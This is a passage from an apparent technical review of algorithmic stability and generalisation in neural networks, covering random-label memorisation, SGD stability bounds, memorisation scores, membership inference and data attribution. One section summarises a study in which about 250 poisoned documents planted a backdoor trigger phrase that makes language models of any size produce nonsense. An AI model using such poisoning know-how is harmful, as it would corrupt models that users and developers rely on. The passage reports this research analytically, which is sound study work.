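|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

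The gap between Inception's training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

The replacement identity makes on-average replace-one stability equal to the expected gap, so it is about 0.9 for Inception on random labels. Pointwise hypothesis stability is also about 0.9, because the network labels a training image correctly when that image is in the training set, but the remaining data contain no information about its random label. So neither quantity has a small bound that holds for every distribution, at least for this network, training procedure and sample size.

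The networks are not uniformly stable either, since uniform stability would limit the gap between training and test loss on every distribution. This is expected under the 0–1 loss, but it is also true under cross-entropy, the real-valued loss used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. AlexNet and the two simpler networks reached a training cross-entropy of practically zero on random labels, but no predictor can average less than ln 10, or about 2.3, on fresh random labels.

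An SVM with a fixed λ cannot do this. With λ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, its expected gap under the clipped loss is at most 0.002. On coin-flip labels, the clipped risk is at least 0.5, so the expected training loss is at least 0.498, even if the SVM labels every training example correctly.

The experiment does not rule out hypothesis stability, which concerns predictions at fresh points. The single-nearest-neighbour rule fails the same test, with a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy on random labels from ten classes, although its hypothesis stability is at most 1/n. Likewise, removing a training example might greatly change a network's prediction at that example but barely change its predictions elsewhere. Error stability also remains possible, because every predictor has the same risk, 0.9, on random labels. Networks might also satisfy every average notion of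 stability on particular distributions, such as correctly labelled photographs.

Explanations based on the size of the model class face the same difficulty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the networks' effective model class cannot be simple, because they can fit random labels, yet they generalise well on natural data.

This is consistent with the theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which covers only short training with shrinking steps. Any training long enough to fit random labels must fall outside those conditions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues call the theorem rather pessimistic because it allows so few passes over the data, and conclude that progress requires a weaker notion of stability.

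Regularisation did not generally prevent memorisation. Inception and the simpler networks still fitted random labels when trained with weight decay. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. On true labels, the same weight decay left AlexNet's training accuracy at 100% and raised its test accuracy from 76.1% to 77.4%. The random-label test therefore neither rules out nor establishes a small stability rate for AlexNet with weight decay.

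### How much can better proofs improve the rates?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stability of SGD* (2021) that the convex bound is the best possible up to a constant. They constructed a smooth convex loss and two training sets for which γ grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes divided by n.

Their non-convex bound improves on the original. When SGD takes steps of c/t and works through the examples in random order, γ is at most of order (T/n)^q/n for small q. With a fixed number of passes, this bound falls as 1/n, whereas the original falls as n^(−1/(q+1)). They also found a loss that reaches the new rate. For constant steps, which are closer to practice, they constructed a non-convex loss for which γ grows exponentially with T. A useful bound for constant steps must therefore assume more about the loss or the data than smoothness. These losses are simple quadratic functions,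 not networks, so the lower bounds do not show that any real network is this unstable.

For linear models whose inputs vary sufficiently in every direction they span, on-average stability is of order 1/n however long training lasts, even with a penalty as small as 1/n⁴. But the theorem behind this result limits the step size to roughly the size of the penalty, so with a penalty that small, training would need about n⁴ steps to move the weights appreciably.

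Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and has a corner at zero, so their loss is not smooth. Corners reduce stability even for convex losses. Suppose the loss is |w| and two runs have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the same example takes them to −0.099 and 0.099, about 100 times as far apart. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves tight bounds for such losses, which contain an extra term of order α√T for T steps of size α. One pass over n examples takes T = n steps, so with the usual choice of α = 1/√n this term is of order 1 and the bound is useless.

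One pass of SGD nevertheless reaches the optimal excess risk on such losses, of order 1/√n. Each example is new when SGD uses it, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the slope of the risk, and the result does not depend on stability. This argument fails from the second pass onwards. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess risk to a constant, however large n is. The worst-case excess risk is of order 1/(αT) + α√T, so even the best constant step size for two passes gives only n^(−1/4). Their construction is a convex problem designed to cause overfitting, with about 512 weights per training example. It shows that stability can matter a great deal once training examples repeat, as they do in most network training.

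*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) bounds the possible gradients throughout the training of a specific network, instead of using universal constants such as L and B. It then uses these bounds to calculate the worst effect of substituting a given number of examples.

### Very wide networks

A network's training loss can be almost convex if its layers are wide enough. When a layer has many units, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so training stays near the starting weights, where negative curvature is weak. Each step can then multiply the distance between two training runs by at most a factor close to 1.

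Richards and Kuzborskij used this to prove on-average stability for gradient descent on the whole training set with a constant step size. They considered networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and fixed output weights. If weights at distance D from their initial values fit the training data exactly, the expected gap is of order D²/n, as long as αT is at most n. The bound depends on the data through D, so it can be small for true labels and large for random ones, because fitting random labels may require the weights to move much further.

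However, the width must be at least of order (αT)⁵. For n = 50,000 and αT = √n, that is about 560 billion hidden units, ignoring constants, compared with 512 in the simple networks above. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) relaxes this requirement and extends the analysis to SGD, but still covers only networks with one hidden layer.

Bounds for deeper networks usually assume that the classes are separable at the start of training. Each input's features are the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to its weights, and a linear rule on these features must separate the classes by some margin r. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves a bound for this case that does not grow with width. The rate is of order 1/(nr²), but the constant grows exponentially with depth,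 and the activation must be smooth. The required width is of order (1/r)^(6 × depth + 4), up to other factors, or roughly 10²² units for a margin of 0.1 and three layers.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) obtains a rate of depth⁶/(nr²) for ReLU networks, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the depth factor, this matches the best rate for SVMs. The width in the same example falls to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The proof measures how well the networks near the starting weights could fit random labels, rather than using stability, because stability proofs usually need a smooth activation.

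Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for regression in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*. Deep ReLU networks reach the same optimal rates as kernel methods if they are wide enough, and the required width grows as a power of the depth, the sample size n and the number of input features. The excess risk falls as n^(−2b/(2b+c)), where b describes the smoothness of the target function and c the capacity of the kernel. For b = 1/2 and c = 1, this is 1/√n.

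The proof compares the network with gradient descent on its neural tangent kernel, a fixed kernel built from the network's gradient features. As the network gets wider, the two make nearly the same predictions. The good rates therefore arise because such a network behaves like a kernel method, the family that includes SVMs. Richards and Kuzborskij cite evidence that this comparison may hold only for networks much wider than those in use, so it may have little relevance to a DenseNet that learns its own features.

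### Homogeneous networks

The 2026 bounds by Ma and colleagues do not require extreme width. They apply to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by any number a > 0 multiplies the output by a^H. A ReLU network with three layers and no constant offsets has H = 3. A deeper network also has H = 3 if all but three of its layers normalise their weights.

Scaling the weights of such a network does not change the sign of its output, so its classifications depend only on the direction of the weight vector. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the loss after rescaling the weight vector to length 1. A step of size α then acts like a step of size α‖w‖^(H−2). For H = 3, if the length of the weight vector shrinks as 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t change its direction only as much as steps of order 1/t would. The older argument applies to these smaller effective steps, and the gap is at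 most of order T^(a/(a+1))/n for a constant a.

The weights shrink because of the theorem's assumptions. The loss is zero for a correct label and equals the size of the output for a wrong one, so it falls when the outputs get smaller. Cross-entropy, by contrast, falls when the outputs on correctly labelled examples get larger. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain noise and that the training loss never falls below half of the lowest possible risk. It proves only that suitable step sizes exist, not that every schedule of order 1/√t is safe. For the theorem to cover several passes over the data with a ReLU network, the effect of the corners must become negligible as n grows.

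The constants are so large that the bound is useful only for short training. In an example from the paper, the loss lies between 1 and 2.83, L is 8.5 and B is 17, so a is at least 34. For n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is about 0.88 after one pass. After just over two passes, it exceeds 1.83, the largest gap this loss allows. The value of a is even larger when there is less label noise.

The limit that Ma and colleagues place on the training loss also excludes networks that fit noisy training data perfectly, including the networks that memorised random labels. They prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because a network whose training loss is less than half of the lowest possible risk must have a gap between training loss and risk of at least half of that lowest risk.

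## How much do trained networks change when their training data change?

To measure a network's stability, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks, some with a given example and some without it, and compare the two groups' averages. They need averages because even two networks trained on the same data differ considerably. They find that a training image often has a large effect on the prediction for that image but rarely on the prediction for any particular new image.

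### Differences between runs on identical data

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness in training contributes to variation between trained networks. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, keeping the other sources fixed. Average accuracy was about 90%.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
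|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the training examples | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Tiny numerical differences in the graphics-processor software | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed between runs, but two runs disagreed on about one image in ten. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent had nearly the same effect as all the other sources of variation combined.

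Accuracy on the whole distribution varies even less between runs than test accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.149 points. If each image had its own error rate and the mistakes on different images were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points. Jordan estimated from the small excess that accuracy on the whole distribution varied by only 0.033 points. Individual predictions varied far more. Only 36% of the runs labelled one test image correctly, and 61% labelled another correctly.

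Choosing the best of several runs therefore usually achieves little. Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The language model BERT-Large was an exception when fine-tuned. Its true accuracy varied by about 2.1 points between runs, so choosing the best run on validation data could produce a real gain.

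The objective of an SVM without a bias term has only one minimum, so there is no such variation if training reaches it. Jordan measured a standard deviation below 0.01 points for a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10.

Training two networks with the same random choices does not make them comparable. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, fixed every source of randomness, copied a network and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different low-loss regions, separated by weights with a higher loss. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. The distance between the copies' weights did not grow exponentially, which agrees with Hardt and colleagues' measurements.

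Removing a training example also changes the weights slightly at the first step that would have used it. If that step comes early, the runs with and without the example may diverge regardless of what it contains. Comparing a single pair of runs therefore cannot show how much the network learned from the example.

This variation alone does not make a network unstable by Hardt and colleagues' definition, which averages over the random choices in training. Researchers can also average over these choices by training many times with and without the example and comparing the average results.

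### Estimating the effect of one example

Feldman and Zhang (2020) carried out the first large study of this kind in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. A score of 1 means that the network gets the label right only if the example is in its training set.

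Estimating this directly would require about 100 runs without each example for a standard error below 0.1, or five million runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang reduced the cost by using the same networks for every example:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this 4,000 times. Each example is then in the training set of about 2,800 networks and absent from that of the other 1,200.
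3. For each example, compare the share of correct predictions in the two groups.

The random choices and the other training examples vary in the same way in both groups, so their effects average out. With these numbers, the standard error is at most about 0.017 for every example. *TRAP (2026)* points out that training one network on a random half of the data and another on the other half already gives an unbiased estimate. But a single pair doesn't average out the random variation, so precise estimates need many networks.

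The memorisation score is closely related to pointwise hypothesis stability under the 0–1 loss. Its average over the training set is the accuracy on examples included in training minus the accuracy on examples left out. In expectation, this equals the generalisation gap, apart from the effect of a small difference in training-set size. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, also express the expected gap as an average of each example's influence on itself.

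### Large effects at training images, few elsewhere

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. About 36% of the CIFAR-100 training images had scores above 0.25, and about 32% of the ImageNet images had scores of at least 0.3. The CIFAR-100 networks had a test accuracy of 72.3%, so if they fitted their training images almost perfectly, the average score must have been about 0.28. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar for other architectures, including a DenseNet, the type of network used in the 2018 experiment on training with validation data.

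*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* repeated the CIFAR-100 measurement with another network and again found scores concentrated around two values. The paper argues that the score mainly reflects whether a network can correctly classify an image it was not trained on. This follows if the network fits nearly every training image, because the first probability in the definition is then close to 1. The same is true of the single-nearest-neighbour rule.

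Feldman and Zhang also measured how training images affect predictions on test images. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct prediction on the test image by at least 0.15.

| Data set | Networks trained | Pairs found | Share of test images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 0.33% |
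| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 8.88% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 2.92% |

Most affected test images depended strongly on only one training image, usually one that looked very similar. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the affected test images and by about 0.2 points on the others.

CIFAR-100 has 500 million possible pairs of a training image and a test image. Even if each of the 1,015 influences had the maximum size of 1, together they would add only 0.000002 to hypothesis stability, a tenth of 1/n. But the study cannot show that hypothesis stability is this small across all pairs. With a standard error of up to 0.017, it could easily miss an average effect of 0.001 in the remaining pairs, which would be 50 times 1/n.

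Most of the memorisation occurred in the layers that compute the network's features. When Feldman and Zhang kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer, 38 training images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. A linear classifier on fixed features was therefore far more stable, but the features came from a network that had already trained on all the images.

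In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 networks to examine what affects memorisation scores. Scores fell as they used more of CIFAR-10, so stability improved with n, but they did not fit a rate. Adding classes from CIFAR-100 raised the scores of images in the original ten classes, even though it also added training data. The highest scores increased with network width. Scores were lower in deeper networks, but those networks also overfitted.

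*Captured by Captions (2025)* studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. On the paper's scale, memorisation averaged 0.586 for images with wrong captions and 0.440 for the rest. Memorisation was only slightly higher in a larger model (0.457) than in a smaller one (0.438).

### Language models and repeated text

For language models, researchers usually measure the change in loss on a text instead of counting correct labels. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo on random halves of a set of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Including a unique record in the training data lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, about nine times the effect of the next most influential record.

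They also gave some records four near-duplicates, each with one word or part of a word changed. The effect of including the original then fell to 0.495, and the most influential near-duplicate had almost as large an effect. But the models reproduced the answers in these records much more closely: the average similarity score was 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

Removing one example can have a small effect even when removing a whole group of similar examples would have a large one. The leave-one-out error can mislead for the same reason, because near-duplicates of the omitted example stay in the training set. If these near-duplicates result from how the data were collected and are rare among future inputs, the leave-one-out error will underestimate the error on those inputs.

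It is harder to detect whether a model trained on a particular document when its training data contain millions of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters on random halves of large collections of web text. They tried to tell from a model's loss on a document whether the model had trained on it. They measured success by the probability that a document the model had trained on scored higher than one it had not, so guessing gives 0.5.

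After one pass through an amount of data suited to each model's size, this probability was between 0.55 and 0.70. If every document had the same effect and the losses were normally distributed, a probability of 0.70 would mean that the loss changed by about three quarters of a standard deviation. That standard deviation includes variation from both the random choices in training and differences in the rest of the data.

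The effect was easier to detect after more passes over the training data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the probability rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. The upper bound on SGD's instability also grows with every pass.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if some training examples were removed, without retraining the model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the error in these estimates into error in estimating the average effect of the data, which a better method can reduce, and variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the estimate applies to one particular network.

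The method gives every training example a weight of 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is not. It works backwards through all the training steps to calculate how fast the loss on a test example changes with each weight. It predicts the effect of removing several examples by adding up their separate effects.

Ilyas and Engstrom predicted a network's losses after the removal of random sets of training examples, and retrained without those examples to check the predictions. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data.

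For small removals, the loss of these networks is therefore almost a linear function of the example weights. This need not contradict the extreme sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues observed, because the method requires a smooth training procedure, in which a small change in the example weights changes the slopes only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the finding that networks are most sensitive at the very beginning of training, but the predictions then ignore the influence of the data used in those first steps.

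A predictable effect may still be large. If removing a certain image from the training set always raised the loss on a test example by 0.5, the change would be easy to predict, but the network would be unstable at that example.

When effects add up, however, random removals can also be used to estimate average stability. If helpful and harmful images roughly balance, removing a random 1% of 50,000 images typically changes the loss by √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22, times the root-mean-square effect of one image. If the loss typically changed by 0.01, one image would typically change it by about 0.00045. The combined change is far easier to measure than the effect of a single removal, but the estimate applies to one fixed set of random choices and gives little information about the worst case.

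The method needs a lot of compute to study many predictions, because each test example takes three to five times as much as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation (2026)* addresses this problem.

### A few harmful documents in any amount of data

Removing training examples at random would almost never reveal the effect of examples designed to do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied such examples in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make the models produce nonsense after a particular phrase.

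With 250 of these documents, the effect was about equally strong in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the team saw no successful attack.

This is evidence against a useful worst-case rate of 1/n. If replacing one document changes the loss at any point by at most γ, replacing 250 changes it by at most 250γ. If γ were c/n, 20 times as much data would make this limit 20 times smaller, but the measured effect did not shrink. At least one of the 250 replacements must account for at least 1/250 of the total change, so if the effect stays constant as n grows, γ cannot fall towards zero.

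No finite experiment can rule out a 1/n rate with a very large constant c, but such a bound would guarantee nothing at the sizes tested. The larger models might also have been more sensitive, which could have hidden a benefit from more data. But Souly and colleagues found similar results when they gave the 600-million- and two-billion-parameter models half or twice the usual amount of data. When they fine-tuned existing models, the number of harmful documents also mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

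The experiment provides little evidence about average stability, for which the training documents and the test point are all ordinary random draws. Such draws would almost never include the harmful documents or the phrase that triggers the effect, and the models behaved normally without that phrase. Hypothesis stability could therefore be good, and the expected generalisation gap small, even though uniform stability is poor.

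The single-nearest-neighbour rule is also very stable at random fresh points, even though one wrongly labelled example determines its predictions at the inputs closest to that example, however large the training set. An SVM with a fixed λ is better protected, because if its kernel never exceeds 1, replacing 250 examples changes its score at any point by at most 250/(λn). For λ = 0.01, this limit is 0.025 with a million examples and 0.00125 with 20 million.

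## Can a network generalise when its stability is weak?

Uniform stability guarantees a small generalisation gap, but a network can have a small gap without it. By the replacement identity, on-average replace-one stability on the particular data distribution determines the expected gap. For the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, the gap was about 0.9 with random labels and about 0.14 with the true ones.

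A network that always fits its training set exactly and has a test error of 5% has a generalisation gap of 0.05. If a fresh example replaces one of its training examples, the retrained network mislabels the old example 5% of the time instead of never, so its replace-one stability is also 0.05. Both numbers stay the same even if, on some very unlikely training set, a single example could reverse every prediction.

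This does not explain why the test error is 5%. Calling an interpolating network stable in this sense only restates that it is accurate.

An explanation also has to involve the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). 19¹⁶ functions fit these observations, and f(0) takes each of the 19 values in equally many of them, so the observations alone do not favour 0, the value most people would guess. Averaged over all these functions, every learner is right on an unseen input one time in 19. A learner that interpolates can therefore have a small generalisation gap only on the kinds of function it is biased towards. A heavily regularised SVM can keep its gap small on every distribution because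 its training loss can also be high when the data do not suit it.

### What weaker notions gain and lose

In 2018, Kuzborskij and Lampert introduced a notion of stability between uniform and on-average stability. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* defines it as the change in loss averaged over training sets, with the worst possible replacement example and test point. For the majority vote on 100 fair coin tosses, it is about 0.04, whereas uniform stability is 1, because averaging weights evenly split samples by how often they occur.

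Such measures can be small on natural data even when uniform stability is not, but they depend on the data distribution, which the user does not know. They also usually bound only the expected gap. An interpolating network's gap is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies, but it gives a weak bound. If the expected gap is 0.05, at most 10% of training sets can give a gap of 0.5 or more. At 95% confidence the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible gap.

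Gradient descent also remains difficult to analyse when stability is averaged over training sets. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that the bounds by Hardt and colleagues and, later, by Kuzborskij and Lampert typically become uninformative when training is long. The proofs also require the weights to stay close when the data change, although networks with very different weights can make identical predictions. For example, reordering the units in a layer changes the weights but not the output.

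### Certifying one training procedure

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* calculates a bound for a particular network and data set in four steps:

1. Choose a number k and let anyone replace up to k training examples with anything. At every training step, calculate a lower and an upper limit for each weight that hold whatever the replacements are.
2. Pass a test example through the network with these ranges in place of single weights. This gives a range for its loss, and the width of the range limits how much the replacements can change that loss.
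3. Repeat for several values of k, multiply each limit by e^(−k/√n), and take the largest result. The calculation includes k = n, where every example may differ.
4. Multiply by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 at 95% confidence. The result limits the expected gap over all training sets, although the user has only one.

Step 4 depends on step 3. Because distant data sets count for less, replacing one training example changes the logarithm of the final value by at most 1/√n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that this logarithm is rarely far below its average on any one data set. But the discount grows slowly with distance. With 500 examples, the limit for a data set with 51 of them replaced still counts for a tenth of its value.

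The networks in the experiments were small. Most had one hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples. One separated odd from even handwritten digits, another separated animals from vehicles using features from a fixed ResNet-18, and others detected hate speech using features from fixed language models. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds with a full guarantee, and about as tight as numerical estimates that have no guarantee. They loosened with more layers and can loosen with longer training, because the ranges for the weights widen at every step. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the test point with the largest possible change lay far from the data, which helps to explain why uniform stability is so pessimistic.

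Measuring the average width in step 2 on validation examples raises the final limit. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and the default settings, the limit is at least about 7.5% of the loss's certified range, even for a network whose output does not depend on its training data.

The method also cannot certify a network that interpolates, meaning one that fits every training set exactly. The replacement example can be anything, including the test input itself with either the right or the wrong label. The network would then predict that label, so its 0–1 loss on that input could be 0 or 1. The range of possible losses therefore has width 1 at every test point, even if the true gap is 0.05. The certified networks avoid this through short training and gradient clipping, and tighter clipping gave tighter bounds.

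The paper proposes using these bounds to help choose between models, but warns that a network may have a smaller bound only because it is easier to verify. A user who ranked networks by their bounds could favour shallow ones for that reason alone.

### Networks with the smallest possible weights

El Harzli and colleagues study networks that do interpolate. Their networks have L fully connected ReLU layers without constant offsets, and fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. This is an idealised picture of long training with weight decay. They call such a network stable if replacing one example changes its output at a fresh point by at most ε, except with some fixed probability, where ε shrinks as a power of n. They prove stability under three conditions:

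- Some network can fit the data exactly with no layer's norm above B, and B does not grow with n.
- One layer, number k, has a weight matrix very close to rank one.
- The part of the network before that layer is already stable.

A rank-one layer passes on a single number for each input. Scaling the input of the later ReLU layers scales their output equally, so they can only multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The number cannot be tiny on a training example, because the later layers would then need large weights to reach the label. If one training example changes, the networks trained before and after the change both output the correct label on any example they share, and their stable early layers produce nearly the same number for it. Their constants must therefore be nearly equal, and so must their outputs on new inputs.

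If layer k has exactly rank one, the output changes by at most 1 + 8B^(2L−k+1) times the change in the early part. For L = 8 layers and k = 7, this factor is 9 if B = 1 and 8,193 if B = 2. If n = 50,000 examples and the early part changes by 1/n, the output changes by at most about 0.0002 when B = 1 and 0.16 when B = 2.

Much depends on the third condition, and El Harzli and colleagues leave open when it holds. They can derive the second from earlier work, but only for extremely deep networks. If B = 2 and a three-layer network can fit the data, guaranteeing a layer within 1% of rank one takes about 209 layers, and the factor above would then exceed 10⁶⁴. Trained networks of ordinary depth often have such layers, so the depth requirement may be far too pessimistic.

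A small example shows why the low-rank layer matters. A three-layer network trained on two inputs, (1/2, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1, outputs 1 at (1/2, 0). If (1/4, 0) replaces the first input, the output at (1/2, 0) doubles to 2, although the early part, as the paper defines it, has not changed. The predicted class is still correct, and an example with only two training inputs does not show that such instability persists as n grows.

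El Harzli and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The networks started from the same weights but were trained on separate sets of up to 10,000 images. As the training sets grew, the differences between networks shrank at about the same rate in the early layers as in the full output, and the later weight matrices approached rank one. This supports the proposed mechanism. But the networks shared no training images, so the experiments do not measure the effect of replacing a single image.

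This result also doesn't fully establish generalisation. The paper derives a small gap from a theorem that assumes uniform stability, but its main result allows exceptions and covers only fresh points. The single-nearest-neighbour rule is also stable at fresh points, yet with noisy labels its gap doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows. The first condition may rule out such labels, since fitting more and more random errors would probably require ever larger weights.

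### Can noise stay out of test predictions?

Litman and Guo try to explain how networks generalise when the labels are noisy. They describe training in terms of the vector of the network's outputs on all n examples. A direction in the space of these vectors is a pattern of simultaneous changes in the outputs, such as a higher output on one photograph and a lower output on another. They divide the directions into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it did not.

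Error in the reservoir provably cannot affect any test prediction, because training changes outputs only by changing weights, and error in the reservoir does not change any weight. Directions in which training reduced the loss only slightly can have only a slight effect on test predictions. The result holds even if the network's features change a great deal during training, which the theory of very wide networks does not allow.

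However, the reservoir contains error that training has not removed, rather than noise that the network has fitted. A network with zero training error has no such error left, so it must have fitted any wrong labels through the signal channel. Litman and Guo's experiment with 20% wrong labels is consistent with this. The training loss fell to almost zero, the test loss rose, and the signal channel contained wrong labels as well as real structure.

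The argument for noise in the signal channel relies on the randomness of SGD. A real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Noise differs from batch to batch and partly cancels, leaving a random fluctuation and a steady push. The fluctuation grows only as the square root of training time, and the steady push is of order 1/√n times as large as a real pattern's. For n = 50,000, this factor is about 0.0045.

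But the 1/√n factor depends on a stability assumption. Replacing two training examples must change the gradient at one of them, in the noise direction, by only about 1/n. A network that has memorised an example has almost no gradient there, but the gradient could be large if the network had been trained without it. The assumption is therefore hard to reconcile with the high memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang measured. Because this part of the theory assumes stability, it cannot explain where stability comes from.

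Litman and Guo also prove that, under the squared loss, changes in test predictions during training are an exact linear function of changes in training predictions. In a numerical check, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991. This relationship does not guarantee that the test predictions are good. They construct two networks that behave identically on the training set throughout training but differ on a test point.

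The practical evidence comes from an optimiser modified to update a weight only when the average gradient in a batch of b examples is larger than the standard deviation divided by √(b − 1). In a batch of 101, the average must exceed a tenth of the standard deviation. On a modular arithmetic task, where networks usually memorise long before they generalise, a network trained with this rule reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. The rule also raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641 when Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. Filtering out gradients on which examples disagree can help, but the need for a filter suggests that ordinary training does not suppress all the noise.

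### Why a good learner may have to memorise

All these accounts treat strong dependence on single examples as something to limit. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on some data a learner needs this dependence to reach a low risk.

The argument concerns data with many rare subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from an unusual angle. Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a subpopulation, and its label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, memorising the example lowers the risk by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. The two cases look the same in the training set, so a learner can get the reduction in risk only by memorising the useless examples as well.

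Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so. In the basic model, inputs come from a finite list, and

expected risk ≥ lowest possible risk + τ × expected number of unfitted single examples

where a single example is one whose input occurs once in the training set, and τ is the average frequency of such inputs. In Feldman's numerical case, there are 50,000 possible inputs, 50,000 training examples and ten equally common classes, and the i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are single, and τ is about 0.47/n. The lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the single examples loses about seven points more. If such a learner guesses their labels and is right a tenth of the time, the training errors and gaps follow:

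| Learner | Training error | Risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises single examples | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Guesses their labels | 15% | 22% | 7 points |

The second learner is about twice as stable by the on-average replace-one measure, and clearly worse.

Some wrong labels are worth memorising for the same reason. If a label is the only evidence about a subpopulation and is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to memorise it. But if many other examples from the same subpopulation contradict it, memorising it can only do harm.

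Real inputs rarely repeat, so Feldman extends the theorem to subpopulations of similar inputs. The extended theorem assumes that learning one example also tends to change predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. This assumption is natural for nearest neighbours. Feldman shows that it also holds for linear classifiers, including SVMs, in high dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough, but it is only plausible for deep networks.

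Feldman cites differentially private training as evidence that memorisation can help a network generalise, since strong privacy prevents the network from memorising individual labels. In one earlier study, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training also adds noise, which can lower accuracy for other reasons. Feldman and Zhang's later experiment provides more direct evidence. When they removed memorised training images, accuracy fell sharply on the test images that depended on them.

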